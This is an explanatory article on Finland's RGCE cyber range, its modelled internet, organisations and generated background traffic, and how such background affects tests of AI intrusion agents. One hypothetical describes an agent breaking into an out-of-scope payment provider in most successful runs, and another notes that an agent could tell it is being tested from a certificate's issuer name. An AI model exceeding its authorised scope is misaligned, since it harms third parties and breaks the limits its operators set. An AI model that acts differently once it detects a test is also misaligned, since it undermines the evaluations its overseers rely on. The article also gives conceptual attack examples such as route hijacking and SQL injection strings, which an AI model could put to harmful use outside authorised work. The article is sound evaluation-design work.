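# Finland's RGCE cyber range and the value of a realistic background for testing AI intrusion agents

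## What RGCE is and what "background" means in a cyber range

RGCE (Realistic Global Cyber Environment) is a cyber range in Jyväskylä, a city in central Finland. A cyber range is a closed network of real or virtual machines in which people can carry out attacks and defend against them without harming outside systems. RGCE imitates the internet, with simulated internet providers, public services, organisations and the people who use them, but has no connection to the real internet. JYVSECTEC (Jyväskylä Security Technology), the cyber security centre of Jamk University of Applied Sciences, has run RGCE since 2011 and holds Finland's national cyber security exercises in it.

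*Cyber Range Features Checklist List of European Providers* (2025), from the European Cyber Security Organisation (ECSO), a membership body for the field, defines a cyber range as simulating users and their activities as well as machines. The definition also includes the internet, public and third-party services around the modelled organisation. Few ranges went that far in 2020, when a survey by Jamk found 39 in Europe, seven of them in Finland. Many modelled the systems of a particular industry, but few modelled realistic internet use, and ordinary office networks were less common than the researchers had expected.

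### One attack, with and without visitors

Suppose a company sells furniture from a public website. Customers can upload photographs of damaged goods, but the upload form mistakenly accepts programs too. An attacker who finds the form can upload a program, run it on the web server, read the database password from a settings file, log in to the database and copy the customer records. This chain of weaknesses, from the starting point to the goal, is called the attack path.

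A tester could build a range with only the attacker's machine, the web server and the database. If the attacker sends 2,000 requests in an hour while looking for the form, the server's log for that hour has 2,000 lines, all from the attacker, so anyone who opens it sees the attack. The attacker's job is also easy, because the network has only two other machines and both matter.

Now the tester adds 4,000 visitors, each of whom opens 25 pages in the same hour. The log grows to 102,000 lines, and the attacker's share falls to about 2 per cent. Some visitors mistype their passwords, and a search engine's crawler requests pages that no longer exist, so failed requests alone no longer identify the attacker. A defender who blocks too many addresses will lock out customers. If the tester also gives the company an office network, with a mail server, shared folders and forty laptops, the attacker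 has to work out which machines lead to the customer records.

The upload form, the settings file and the records are unchanged. Everything the tester added is background, which means the hosts, services, users, traffic, data and organisations in a range that are not on the attack path.

In an exercise, people on the red team attack, those on the blue team defend, and those on the white team direct and observe. *Instructions for organising cyber exercises* (2020), a manual from Finland's National Cyber Security Centre, has separate sections on the teams in a technical exercise and on modelling the environment they work in.

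### Who runs RGCE, and what Finnish policy asks of it

JYVSECTEC belongs to Jamk's Institute of Information Technology and does research, development and training. Research.fi's *RGCE Cyber Arena*, an entry in Finland's national research register, gives 2011 as the start of activity and describes an isolated private cloud. The cloud contains a simulated internet, organisations from particular industries, and simulated users whom operators control centrally. Because nothing can leak out, researchers can use real attacks and malware there and record the traffic at several network layers. According to Jamk, the range has more than 6,000 virtual machines. The register's term "cyber arena" refers to the same range; Jamk's 2020 survey found the field's terminology generally inconsistent.

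Finland adopted its first Cyber Security Strategy in January 2013. Fourteen months later the Security Committee, which monitors and coordinates the strategy, approved 74 measures for putting it into effect. Measure 53 in the committee's *Kansallisen kyberturvallisuusstrategian toimeenpano-ohjelma* (2014) calls for JYVSECTEC to develop and maintain an exercise environment and run exercises there in which organisations practise against various threats and methods of attack. The measure is listed under examples of education and research projects and does not use the name RGCE. A January 2016 assessment found that five of the measures had significant effects, including the development of JYVSECTEC, according to the committee's *Implementation Programme for Finland’s Cyber Security Strategy for 2017–2020* (2018), which gives no figures for those effects.

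The plan now in force is the Finnish Government's *Implementation plan for Finland's Cyber Security Strategy 2024-2035* (2024). Its measure 2.8, which runs from 2026 to 2030, aims to ensure that KYHA, the series of national exercises held in RGCE, continues, and to develop exercise environments that match current threats. The plan does not mention RGCE or JYVSECTEC, and it mentions Jamk only as joint leader, with the University of Jyväskylä, of the existing competence networks in higher education.

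Jamk describes its own role in stronger terms. Jamk says on its *Cyber Security* page that the strategy programmes mention RGCE as a "responsible implementer of cyber exercises". Lötjönen (2026), in slides about Jamk's exercises, calls RGCE Finland's national cyber security exercise environment, though the slide does not name the body that gave it that title. Jamk's record supports much of this. It has organised the KYHA exercises since 2013, in cooperation with the Ministry of Transport and Communications and with guidance from the Security Committee (Jamk, 2024). The difference between the exercises and the range still matters to a reader who wants to book or copy RGCE, because the present plan protects the exercises, and RGCE only so far as they need it. Neither measure 53 nor measure 2.8 mentions tests of AI systems.

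### Five kinds of background

The parts of a background affect an attacker in different ways, so a tester who asks for "a realistic range" has not specified much. Five kinds of background should be considered separately.

Internet infrastructure connects the furniture company to everyone else. It includes the providers that carry its traffic, the name servers that turn a web address into the address of a machine, and the routes between countries. On a small test network, the attacker and the target are often side by side, and the tester gives the attacker the target's address. With a modelled internet between them, the attacker may have to look the company up first, and can attack from a server that appears to be in another country.

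Background traffic is network traffic that the range generates to look like ordinary use rather than an attack. In the example, the 100,000 page views are background traffic. *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (Kampourakis, Kavallieratos and colleagues, 2025) says that training for critical infrastructure may require realistic traffic, including the industrial protocols that machines in a plant use to exchange commands and readings. A simulated water works, for example, would need this industrial traffic as well as web visits to have a realistic background.

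One kind of background is the organisation environment, a modelled company or authority inside the range with its own network, services, staff accounts, data and sector-specific systems. For a national healthcare exercise, RGCE included models of patient information systems, hospital pharmacies and home care systems (Jamk, 2025). The data can include old invoices, long email threads and passwords that give access to nothing of interest. An attacker has to read at least some of it to find out that it is useless.

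An active defender is a person or program that watches the range during a test and can respond to the attacker by blocking, isolating or evicting it. Simulated visitors, by contrast, keep shopping whatever the attacker does. In a national exercise, the defenders are the people being trained. In a test of an AI attacker, they are part of the attacker's environment, and the tester has to decide whether to include any, how skilled they should be and what tools they get.

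A third-party system is one that the attacker can reach from the test network but whose owner the tester is not authorised to attack. The furniture company's payment provider would be an example. Whether a system is third-party depends on the tester's permission, so the same machine can be a target in one test and third-party in another. The Legal Register Centre's *National cyber exercise targeted online services familiar to citizens*, a state agency's account of a KYHA exercise, describes disruptions aimed at Suomi.fi identification, a login service that citizens use with public administration, and at systems with data on properties and apartments. In a test whose brief covered only one company, an imitation of the same login service would be out of bounds, even if the agent found a way in.

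### How an AI intrusion agent gets its score

An AI intrusion agent is a language model with tools that tries to break into a network and move through it with little or no human help. The model only produces text, so a surrounding program runs the commands it writes on a machine inside the range and returns the output. The model reads the output and writes its next command. This loop continues until the agent reaches the goal, gives up, or uses up the time or amount of text the tester allows. Any report of the result should state that limit, since an agent with more attempts may get further.

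Testers commonly measure progress in steps. The attack on the furniture company has six: find the form, upload the program, run it, read the password, log in to the database, and copy the records. An agent that reads the password and then gets stuck has completed four of six. Counting steps distinguishes an agent that nearly succeeds from one that barely starts, but it gives every step equal weight, even though one may be far harder than the rest. It also works poorly when an agent reaches the records by a route the designers didn't anticipate, and a bigger range may well contain more such routes.

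The simpler measure is whether the agent reached the goal. One run is weak evidence, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, and the same agent may find the form in ten minutes in one run and miss it in the next. So testers repeat the run from the same starting state and report a success rate. Even after ten runs, that rate is very uncertain. If the agent succeeds in 3 of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate is about 7 to 65 per cent.

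One way background could affect such a result is by changing the score. A tester could check this by giving the same agent the same attack path on a silent network and on a populated one. Suppose the agent reaches the goal in 7 of 10 runs on the silent network and in 4 of 10 on the populated one. That looks like an effect of the background, but with so few runs it could be chance.

It could also change what the score means, even when the numbers agree. Suppose the agent succeeds in 7 runs of 10 on both networks. Its successes on the silent network show that it can carry out the chain of steps when nothing is in its way. If the populated network had competent defenders who were free to throw the agent out, its successes there also show that it reached the records before anyone stopped it. But if the logs show that it broke into the payment provider on the way in five of the seven successful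 runs, most of those successes also violated the brief, which the agent had no opportunity to do on the silent network.

The answers may differ between kinds of background. If nobody is watching the network, page views from 4,000 shoppers may make no difference to an agent that never looks at the traffic, but if a defender is watching, they may determine whether the agent is noticed.

Buyers of ranges tend to take the value of realism for granted. Kampourakis and colleagues point out that the checklists from the US standards institute NIST and from ECSO record whether a range has a feature, but not how much the feature matters. They therefore compare ten criteria in pairs and compute a weight for each. They had ChatGPT play the experts who make the comparisons, so the weights reflect a language model's judgement of what matters for training in critical infrastructure. These weights may help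 someone choose a training platform, but a tester can't use them to work out how many more or fewer steps an AI agent would complete once background traffic from shoppers is added.

### What is public about RGCE

Nearly everything known about RGCE comes from Jamk's research papers, student theses and press releases, with some shorter accounts from agencies that took part in exercises. The theses can be quite technical. *Technical specification for federation of cyber ranges*, a master's thesis that cites RGCE as an example, sets out 17 requirements for a network joining several ranges and a checklist for using the joined ranges in an exercise. The press releases give totals. *Cyber attacks may call for government-level decision-making* (2025), for example, reports nearly EUR 25 million of development work on exercise expertise and technology since 2011. The releases are also promotional,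 which makes them weak evidence of how realistic the range is. The Finnish Information Security Association named RGCE the Information Security Service of the year in October 2022, according to Jamk (2022), but it cited the national expertise that the exercises had built up and no measurement of realism.

Jamk has not published the range's full topology, its prices or the results of the exercises. Outsiders therefore cannot find out how many hosts a modelled hospital has, how often a blue team caught the red team, or how long that took. Jamk is probably withholding some of this deliberately, since detailed results would show where a real authority's defence had failed.

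As of October 2026, there is also no public record of anyone scoring an AI intrusion agent in RGCE. The register entry lists artificial intelligence among its keywords, and a headline on Jamk's website announces that the KYHA exercise of 21–25 September 2026 "targeted" artificial intelligence for the first time. The natural reading is that AI was under attack. Evidence on how AI attackers behave amid background therefore has to come from other ranges, while RGCE shows how much background a range can hold.

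## Building a closed copy of the internet and its organisations

A copy of RGCE has to start with the network between the organisations, because every company or hospital added later depends on it. The closest thing to a public specification is a master's thesis commissioned by JYVSECTEC, *Requirements for technical environment of cyber security exercises* (Vatanen, 2015). It lists 35 requirements drawn from research papers, handbooks and personal experience of running exercises. By a reasonable count, 17 of them concern realism: the eight on the modelled internet, four on the defended organisations, two on attacks (network capacity and online advertising) and the three on simulated users and traffic. The rest deal mainly with isolation, the teams' tools and control of the exercise.

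Vatanen listed general requirements and did not record which of them RGCE met. A builder can use the list as a checklist, and a buyer can use it to decide what to ask JYVSECTEC.

### Providers and routes

On the real internet, a few very large carriers, called tier 1 providers, connect the continents. Smaller providers buy access from them and sell it on to homes and companies. *Analysis of Approaches to Internet Traffic Generation for Cyber Security Research* (Kokkonen, Hämäläinen and colleagues, 2015) describes a copy of this hierarchy in RGCE, from tier 1 providers through small local providers to individual home and company connections. In such a network, a request from a customer's home to the furniture company crosses several providers, and something can go wrong at any of them.

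Internet providers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which addresses they can reach. Vatanen asks for routers that follow the published BGP standards and for the numbers that identify real providers' networks. A simpler substitute would carry ordinary traffic just as well, but it would rule out attacks on the routing itself.

Suppose the furniture company's provider announces a block of 1,024 addresses that includes the web server. A rogue provider then announces a smaller block of 256 addresses that also includes it. Routers prefer the announcement for the smaller block, so they send the customers' traffic to the rogue provider. If one route back to the company still works, the attacker can read the traffic and pass it on without customers noticing. If the range's builder had fixed every route by hand, the false announcement would have no effect.

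Capacity is harder to copy, since nobody can afford to rebuild the internet's real bandwidth for an exercise. Vatanen's solution is to scale the links down so that a flood of traffic can still fill them. In one type of flood, the attacker sends short queries to name servers and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the servers send their much longer answers to the victim. Vatanen cites a figure of up to 54 times as much traffic in the answers as in the queries. At that ratio, 2 megabits per second of queries produce 108 megabits per second of answers, enough to fill a 100-megabit-per-second link.

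Scaling also affects other attacks. Copying 10 gigabytes of customer records takes about 80 seconds at 1 gigabit per second and more than 13 minutes at 100 megabits per second. A tester who limits an AI agent's time, or lets defenders try to interrupt the copying, should therefore report the link speeds with the result.

### Real addresses without real owners

An ordinary laboratory network uses private addresses, such as those that begin with 10. Anyone may reuse these addresses inside their own network, so they are not tied to any country. A defender who sees an attack from 10.0.0.7 knows at once that it comes from inside the laboratory.

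RGCE can use public addresses that belong to other organisations because it has no connection to their networks. If it were connected, traffic meant for the range might reach an address's real owner, or the range's copy might make the real owner unreachable. Using these addresses therefore requires isolation even when nobody is running an attack.

Isolation also lets RGCE use accurate location data for every address, according to Kokkonen and colleagues. Location data is essentially a table that matches blocks of addresses to places. If the red team's machine gets an address that the table places in Brazil, the furniture company's logs show an attack from Brazil, even though the machine may be in the same rack as the web server. A firewall that blocks by country and a bank's check for logins from unusual places both work as they would on the real internet. To move the attacker to another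 country, the staff connect its machine to a different modelled provider and change the address. Kokkonen and colleagues add that both real and virtual devices operate as if they were on the real internet.

An address does not reproduce the delay that distance causes, however. Light in a glass fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a signal from Finland to São Paulo and back, some 22,000 kilometres, takes more than 100 milliseconds. A round trip between two machines in one server room takes about a millisecond or less. An attacker can detect the difference by timing a few replies. Vatanen's requirement for providers covers different transmission technologies but does not mention delay. A builder can add delay with software on the routers, and should do so if the test depends on the agent believing that the target is far away.

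### The services that everyone shares

When a customer types the furniture company's web address into a browser, the laptop looks up the site's numeric address. A root server points it to the server for names ending in .fi, which points it to the company's name server. The browser then connects to the site and receives a certificate, a signed statement that the site belongs to the company. The browser checks who signed the certificate and uses the laptop's clock to check whether it has expired. Then the page loads, perhaps with a map or a payment form from another company.

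On a closed network, the builder has to supply all of these services. The table lists the main ones, with Vatanen's requirements and the usual results of leaving one out.

| Shared service | What Vatanen asks for | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Name resolution | Several root servers, many servers for endings such as .fi, and a server for each organisation, spread across providers | Links, mail addresses and programs that use names lead nowhere |
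| Time | A common source available across the whole range | Investigators cannot put logs from different machines in order; some logins fail |
| Certificates | A trusted root authority that delegates to others | Browsers warn about every site, so a forged site no longer stands out |
| Mail | Mail servers for each organisation, with access through a browser | Phishing, password resets and ordinary office contact stop |
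| Web sites and social media | News, social media, forums and sites that criminals use | Simulated staff have nowhere to browse; malware that takes orders through social media loses its channel |
| Cloud services | Data centres in several places, with users directed according to location | Shared files and remote office programs stop working |
| Software updates | Repositories whose contents the organisers control | Machines report failed updates, and defenders cannot practise patching |

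Certificates take more work than the table shows. A real certificate authority will not sign a certificate for a range's copy of somebody else's bank, so the builder has to create a root authority and install its certificate on every machine, including the attacker's. Otherwise, an AI agent's tools may refuse to open the company's website, and the tester will record a failure that has nothing to do with hacking. The authority also needs a realistic name, because every certificate shows its issuer, and an agent that sees "Exercise Root Authority" has a strong hint that it is in a test.

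The update repositories also let organisers simulate a zero-day attack, which uses a hole for which no fix exists. Few organisers have an unknown hole to use in training, so Vatanen's solution is to hold back updates. If a manufacturer fixed a hole in March but the range's repository contains only updates up to February, the blue team can't repair the hole, and for them it works like a zero-day. This method works less well for testing an AI agent, because the agent's training text may describe the hole. Its success would then show that it can use a known weakness, but would be poor evidence that it can discover one.

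Some security products stop working properly when they cannot reach their manufacturer's servers. Vatanen proposes an "airlock" for these, a controlled way to bring in selected services from the real internet, and a separate airlock for files. The file airlock should not rely on a network connection, so that nothing can leak back out through one. Vatanen also suggests stopping security products' updates at the same date as everything else's. Otherwise a virus scanner with today's data might recognise malware that the scenario presents as new.

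Kokkonen and colleagues write that RGCE contains most services found on the real internet, but they describe its web services only in general terms. Their traffic generator can make requests to name, time and mail servers, and they designed it to work with ordinary, unmodified servers, so RGCE probably had all three kinds of server by 2015. Jamk (2022) describes RGCE as continuously operational, with many of the support services that a global digital society needs. A buyer whose test depends on certificates, cloud services or update repositories should ask JYVSECTEC for an inventory.

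### Building and filling an organisation

Once the shared internet works, the builder can attach organisation environments to it. RGCE gained several through a project for industries that Finland depends on in a crisis. The National Emergency Supply Agency's *Digital world enables continuous cyber security training for critical sectors* reports that the project added the technical environments that organisations in the selected industries actually use. Exercises followed in logistics, water supply and finance. The water environment includes surface water plants, water towers, booster stations and wastewater pumping stations (Jamk, 2025). RGCE also has the hospital and home care systems from the healthcare exercise, and the login and property data services that central government defended in a national exercise, which Jamk reported in June 2023.

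A buyer can learn from these lists what the environments represent, but not how much of each one works. Vatanen's requirements allow either a mock-up or a working copy of a critical system, depending on the aim of the exercise. A mock-up of a booster station might be a screen on which a water level moves up and down. In a working copy, a controller runs a pump and a program calculates what happens to the water. Suppose the pump keeps a tower of 1,000 cubic metres full while the town draws 200 cubic metres an hour. If an attacker switches the pump off, the tower in the working copy is empty after five hours, but the level on the mock-up keeps moving as before.

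A mock-up may be enough to test whether an agent can find the station's control screen. Testing whether the agent can cause a water shortage requires the working copy, because with a mock-up a staff member would have to decide what the attack would have done.

A simulated organisation consists mostly of ordinary office systems. Vatanen lists a central user directory, file servers, internal web sites, mail, internet telephony and instant messaging, and recommends ready-made templates so that staff can set up a whole company quickly. Simulated employees then log in, open shared files, browse the web and cause incidents for the company's IT staff to handle.

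Templates save work, but they can also create unintended security holes. If forty laptops are copied from one template with the same administrator password, an attacker who takes over one can get into the other thirty-nine. Real companies make this mistake too, so a tester may want to include it. Otherwise, the tester should change the passwords after copying the machines and before the first run.

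The furniture company's forty employees need accounts whose names match across the directory, the mail system and the staff list. The invoices on the file server should refer to orders that exist in the database. If each employee has 500 emails and 100 documents, the builder needs 20,000 emails and 4,000 documents, too many to write by hand. The builder can generate them, but should check every password in the text. A password that happens to work would open a new route to the customer records, making the populated network easier to break into than the empty one.

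Vatanen's list includes file servers but sets no requirement for what the files contain. This omission matters more in a test of a language model, which can read every file it opens, than in an exercise where people defend the network. *Adding realism to cyber security exercises* (Suni and Kontio, 2020) is an open-access article for general readers about populating RGCE, published on JYVSECTEC's blog.

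### What 6,000 virtual machines means

RGCE had more than 6,000 virtual machines, according to Jamk's account of Flagship 1, an online exercise in 2021. That count covers the whole range, including the modelled internet and organisations that had no part in the exercise. The exercise's 36 participants, from 22 organisations and units, worked in teams to investigate an attack on a fictional organisation. RGCE has probably grown since the count, because Jamk was still describing the project for critical industries as current in September 2022.

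The number of machines is only a rough guide to the amount of background. Kokkonen and colleagues point out that one machine can use many addresses and so appear as many hosts. One virtual machine might therefore simulate a thousand home users, while a modelled hospital might need two hundred machines. Some machines only forward traffic, and an attacker may never notice them.

The number of machines an agent can reach matters more than the total number in the range. If a firewall confines the agent to the furniture company's office network of forty laptops and two servers, the other machines may not affect the test. A tester comparing two ranges should ask each operator how many hosts the agent can reach from its starting point, how many of those contain files or accounts, and how many more it can reach only after breaking into something else.

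### Linked organisations and the "cyber arena"

Karjalainen and Kokkonen (2020), in *Comprehensive cyber arena; the next generation cyber range*, argue that a training environment should include the connections between organisations. A company's security depends on its suppliers, customers and service providers, and a failure in one may spread to another in ways that are hard to predict. People who train on one isolated company never see these effects. A range can also hold many organisations without any of them affecting the others, and Karjalainen and Kokkonen reserve the term "cyber arena" for platforms that include the connections.

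They distinguish four kinds of environment. The first contains a single organisation, with its office and industrial systems. The second has two or more organisations that depend on each other. The third adds the layers of the internet and the cloud services that support the businesses, and the fourth models only the internet and its services. A cyber arena should be able to cover all four, along with simulated users, real attacks and tools for running exercises. The term "cyber arena" has not replaced "cyber range", even at Jamk, which called RGCE a cyber arena in its 2022 release and a cyber range in its 2025 release.

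Some links between organisations take more work to build than others. If a modelled internet provider fails, its customers in the range lose their connections because their traffic passes through its routers. A failure at a modelled power company doesn't spread to other organisations by itself, because all the virtual machines draw their electricity from the same real server room. Someone has to write a rule that, for example, switches off the hospital's machines thirty minutes after the power company loses a substation, when the hospital's batteries would have run out. Karjalainen and Kokkonen write that organisers may simulate the knock-on effects of an attack without carrying out the attack.

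Karjalainen and Kokkonen use examples and theories of learning to argue that the links between organisations matter. An attack on an electricity system may disrupt health care, and an attack on an internet provider will probably affect other organisations. They take from the theories the idea that people can best use new skills at work if they learned them in similar conditions. Both points are plausible, but the paper contains no measurements, so it can't show how much a trainee gains when the builder connects two organisations.

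*Pedagogical Basis of Live Cybersecurity Exercises* (Karjalainen, 2021) is a dissertation that includes the paper and two surveys of students who trained in RGCE. In the first survey, 21 of the 86 people invited answered every question, and their ratings of their own knowledge rose clearly on 36 of 44 topics. They answered after the exercise, so they rated their earlier knowledge in hindsight. All 33 students on a later online course answered the same questions, and their ratings rose by a statistically significant amount on 43 topics. The exception was the analysis of individual data packets, for which only one team had used a suitable tool.

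Students evidently felt afterwards that they knew more. But Karjalainen had no comparison group that trained on a single, unconnected organisation, and it might have reported the same gains. To isolate the effect of the links between organisations, one group would have to defend a hospital whose power supply depended on the modelled power company, while another defended the same hospital but heard about the power cut by telephone. The organisers could then compare how quickly each group found the cause.

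Karjalainen and Kokkonen's examples cover services that fail but leave out the access that one organisation gives another, which often interests an attacker more. Vatanen lists such trust relationships among the likely targets identified in earlier research. If the delivery firm has an account on the furniture company's order system, an agent that steals the account can get in without finding the faulty upload form. A builder who models only how failures spread would miss this route, because it involves no power cut or broken connection.

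## Generating the background traffic

RGCE's isolation contains attacks but also excludes ordinary users. Kokkonen and colleagues point out that a closed range has no user traffic of its own in which an attack could hide, so its operators have to generate some.

Researchers could already record real traffic and replay it with the same contents and timing, or measure its statistics, such as the usual gap between packets, and generate new traffic to match. These were the two main methods. Many existing tools, including D-ITG and Netperf, generate a repeatable load for testing networks. They can test whether a link will handle a busy hour, even if the packets contain nonsense. But defenders in an exercise open packets and read server logs, so Kokkonen's team wrote its own generator, in which the contents matter more than the load.

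The team set nine requirements, four of which concern realism. The traffic must follow the rules of each protocol, and it must make sense at several levels, from the addresses on a packet to the web request inside it. Both people and machines must find it as hard as possible to distinguish from real traffic. It must not be a replay, because observers would come to recognise a recording unless it were very long.

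The traffic must be able to come from anywhere in RGCE, so that the location data fits, and it must work with ordinary, unmodified servers. The generator must also be able to produce common attacks, such as floods. For the operators' benefit, one person should be able to start a large volume of traffic from a single point, and the system should run for long periods and recover from most errors by itself.

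### Four ways to make traffic

The simplest generator writes packets directly, with random contents and any sender address. One machine can then imitate the router through which all of a university's traffic leaves. This works as long as nobody looks beyond the addresses. A web request, however, needs a connection that follows the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP). The browser and the server exchange short messages to open the connection, then number the data so that each side can detect a loss and resend the missing part. A random packet belongs to no connection, so the furniture company's server would discard it and log no page view. To fix this, the builder would have to rewrite the TCP software that every operating system already includes. Kokkonen and colleagues see only one benefit in doing so, the ability to forge addresses.

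If the generator instead opens its connections through the operating system, the server handles them as it would a real visitor's. The builder loses some control over individual packets and can no longer forge addresses easily, although one machine can still hold several. The generator must also supply the content sent over each connection. A fixed script is enough to request the same page a thousand times if the response is expected to stay the same. But to imitate a customer who logs in and puts a sofa in the basket, the generator has to react to what the server returns, so the builder has to program a simulated customer.

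Replaying a recording seems to avoid this work, since it captures real customers logging in and buying sofas. To prepare the replay, the builder removes irrelevant packets, joins the rest into complete messages and writes a script of who sends what to whom. The operating system can then send the messages over TCP, which resends any lost data.

Traffic that uses the User Datagram Protocol (UDP), as name lookups usually do, is difficult to replay because UDP doesn't check that packets arrive. If a packet is lost, the two replaying machines can't determine whether to go on to the next line of the script, so they need a separate control channel to stay synchronized.

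Suppose the recording contains a laptop's request for the furniture company's address and the name server's answer. The replaying client announces over the control channel that it is about to send the request, then sends it. The replaying server confirms that the request arrived, announces the answer and sends it, but a router drops the answer. The client reports over the control channel that no answer arrived, so the server sends it again, and this time it gets through.

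An observer between the server and the faulty router, who can't see the control channel, sees one question followed by two identical answers. A real laptop would have asked again, so the observer would have seen a second question before the second answer. Anyone who knows the protocol can tell this traffic is artificial. On a network that loses no packets, the same replay produces one question and one answer, which gives the observer no sign that the traffic is artificial.

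The builder could program the replaying machines with each protocol's rules for lost packets, but that takes about as much work as simulating the clients. Even a perfect replay would repeat the same conversations. Replay also needs a scripted machine at both ends, so it could not include the company's actual web server.

Kokkonen and colleagues therefore chose simulated clients, programs that act like a browser or mail program and respond to whatever the server sends. The method does not allow precise control over packet sizes and timing, and each protocol needs its own module.

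### Nodes, bots and a random link

The generator is structured like a botnet, a network of machines controlled from one place, except that the operators install it on their own machines. A control node at the top has a web page for the operator. Relay nodes below it pass messages on and can connect to other relays to any depth. Traffic nodes at the ends run the bots that generate the traffic. The 2015 paper's names for the three types are King, Slavemaster and Botmaster. Each relay keeps track of every node beneath it, so it can forward an order towards one node or send it to the whole branch.

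To simulate a sale at the furniture company, an operator could put traffic nodes behind modelled providers in Finland, Sweden and Germany and connect them to one relay. A single command would then start browsing in all three countries. Reports and errors from the bots travel back up the tree to the operator's page.

Each bot handles one kind of traffic. By 2015 there were bots for about ten protocols, including those for the web, mail, name lookups, file transfer, time, chat and remote login. Five of the bots were for the web. One browses and another repeatedly tries to log in. The other three try to overload the server, two with deliberately slow requests and one by repeating the same request continuously.

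The browsing bot works in a loop:

1. It downloads a page.
2. It downloads every image, script and style sheet that the page refers to.
3. It looks for links to other pages, on the same site or elsewhere.
4. It picks one at random and starts again.

If the furniture company's front page has twelve images, two scripts and a style sheet, one visit by the bot adds sixteen lines to the server's log, as a visit from a real browser might. The bot chooses links less convincingly. A customer who has just looked at two sofas will probably look at a third, but the bot is as likely to open the privacy policy. Kokkonen and colleagues require requests at human-like intervals, but their description of the loop doesn't explain how the bot decides when to open the next link.

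The loop also has no step for filling in a form, so this bot can't upload a photograph of a damaged chair. If it were the only kind of bot on the site, every upload in the log would come from the attacker, even with 4,000 bots running. A tester whose attack path uses the upload form needs another kind of bot that uploads photographs.

The team found two problems when running the generator. First, a bot that floods a server can also fill its own node's connection, and if the operator's orders use that connection, the order to stop never arrives. Orders therefore need a separate channel. Second, bots ran inside the same process as their traffic node, so one bot that used too much processor time could leave the node unable to communicate. Kokkonen and colleagues concluded that such bots need a speed limit, for example 5,000 packets per second. At 64 bytes a packet, that is about 2.6 megabits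 per second, so filling a 100-megabit-per-second link would take about forty bots.

### What the 2015 evaluation measured

For the evaluation, Kokkonen and colleagues set up a web server with text, pictures and links to 30 sub-pages, and had the browsing bots visit it. They tested this within one computer, on Jamk's local network, and over the real internet between Finland and the Netherlands. On each network they ran 5, 25 and then 125 traffic nodes and recorded 30 minutes of traffic at both ends. From the recordings they calculated the average time between packets from one sender in a conversation, the share of packets lost and the amount of data carried.

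They concluded that the generator scales, that the traffic behaved as expected on all three networks and that the software met its requirements. The measurements support the claim about scale, but none of them compares the bots with real visitors, so the evaluation did not test whether a person or a program could tell them apart. Bots on a 30-page site could be obvious to anyone who read the log and still pass all of these measurements.

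The missing test would not be hard to design. A tester could record an hour of real visits to a web shop, then put a copy of the shop in the range and record an hour of bots using it. The range needs a copy of the same shop because different page names would reveal which clips were real. The tester would then cut 100 short clips from each recording, mix them and ask experienced defenders which were real. Someone guessing would get about 100 of the 200 right, and would get more than 114 right only about one time in fifty. A program trained on other clips from the same recordings would be a stricter test, since it can compare details that no person would think to check.

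The team also tried the generator in national exercises organised by the Finnish Defence Forces. This is good evidence that it can run for days with working defence teams taking part, but Kokkonen and colleagues do not report whether the defenders found the traffic believable.

### Bought traffic and simulated office workers

JYVSECTEC later added BreakingPoint, a commercial product from the network-testing company Ixia. This account comes from Ixia's own case study, and the company had an obvious interest in a flattering result. Ixia says JYVSECTEC's own tools could not fully test diverse environments or generate complex sessions with many users. BreakingPoint simulates application traffic, overload attacks, malware and malformed input across RGCE, with more than 36,000 profiles of attacks and malware. Ixia claims that the product made testing more realistic and increased JYVSECTEC's revenue,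 but an undated summary of the case study includes no measurements of realism.

Keysight, the product's later vendor, makes a similar claim about Cyber Shield 2020, an exercise for more than 800 members of the US National Guard. It says BreakingPoint supplied random background traffic to hide the attacks. This is again a vendor's description of the traffic's purpose. It would be useful to know how much longer the defenders took to find an attack with the traffic switched on.

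Another approach is to simulate users and let ordinary programs produce the traffic. *Generating realistic background traffic Using GHOSTS framework* (Defer, 2023), a master's thesis that uses the cyber range of Belgium's Royal Military Academy, explains why this is attractive for training. If the background traffic hardly varies, trainees learn its patterns after a few sessions and ignore it, so an attack stands out almost as clearly as it would with no background traffic. A tool that emulates users instead produces real traffic from real applications.

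GHOSTS is one such framework, in which simulated people follow a timeline of activities. Defer's method builds the timelines from recordings of real internet use. One program works out when somebody was online, which sites they used and in what order, and a second converts this into timelines. The order can be represented as a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from each activity to each other one. If the recorded person went from a news site to the mail program three times out of ten, the simulated person will do so about 30 per cent of the time. RGCE's browsing bot, as described in 2015, does not reproduce such patterns.

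Defer also warns that nobody can yet model human behaviour perfectly, partly because it keeps changing. A recording from one week in spring contains no summer holidays or end-of-year accounts. A language model could vary what simulated people write to each other, which might reduce the repetition. But the builder would have to check the output, because forty employees all writing in the same model's style would create a new pattern.

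### Attack detectors tested on RGCE's traffic

Researchers also use the generated traffic to develop anomaly detectors, which learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm when something differs. Detectors need attack-free traffic for training and traffic with known attacks for testing. Kokkonen (2016) points out in the dissertation *Anomaly-Based Online Intrusion Detection System as a Sensor for Cyber Security Situational Awareness System* that public collections are often anonymised or contain only old attacks. RGCE can supply both the training and the test traffic. All but one of the dissertation's tests with simulated traffic used the RGCE generator.

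One of them ran for five days on a web server with known security holes. On the first day the bots produced only normal visits, and the detector learned from the server's log. On the other four days the researchers mixed in attacks, including password guessing, scans, floods and attempts to exploit the holes.

Part of the detector examined the text of each request, treating all letters and digits as equivalent so that only their arrangement with the punctuation mattered. A normal request for a product might end in "id=4". An attacker trying to send a command to the database might instead use "id=4' OR '1'='1", and the extra quotation marks and equals signs make it stand out, whatever the product number.

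With the best settings, the detector flagged 97.96 per cent of attack requests and wrongly flagged 0.52 per cent of normal ones when it checked the page requested. When it checked the values sent with a request, such as the product number, it could find every attack. A separate check of the name each browser reports classified 97.5 per cent of requests correctly.

Even the small error rate would matter on a busy site. At the furniture company's 100,000 page views an hour, an error rate of 0.52 per cent would produce 520 false alarms. If the attacker sent only twenty requests in that hour, someone checking the alarms would open about 26 false ones for every real one.

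These results come from bots that ran one program, and real customers may vary more. The test on generated traffic can show that a detector works in principle, but it may understate the detector's error rates, as happened with the best-known simulated traffic in the field. Kokkonen also tested a detector live on real users' data, which is the right next step before using one outside the range.

### The simulated air force base

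In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US defence research agency. To avoid releasing private data, the laboratory simulated the traffic of an air force base and inserted attacks. In *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, Lippmann, Haines and colleagues report more than 200 attacks of 58 types in that year's test, with fewer than ten false alarms a day. Researchers kept using the data for years because they had little else they could share.

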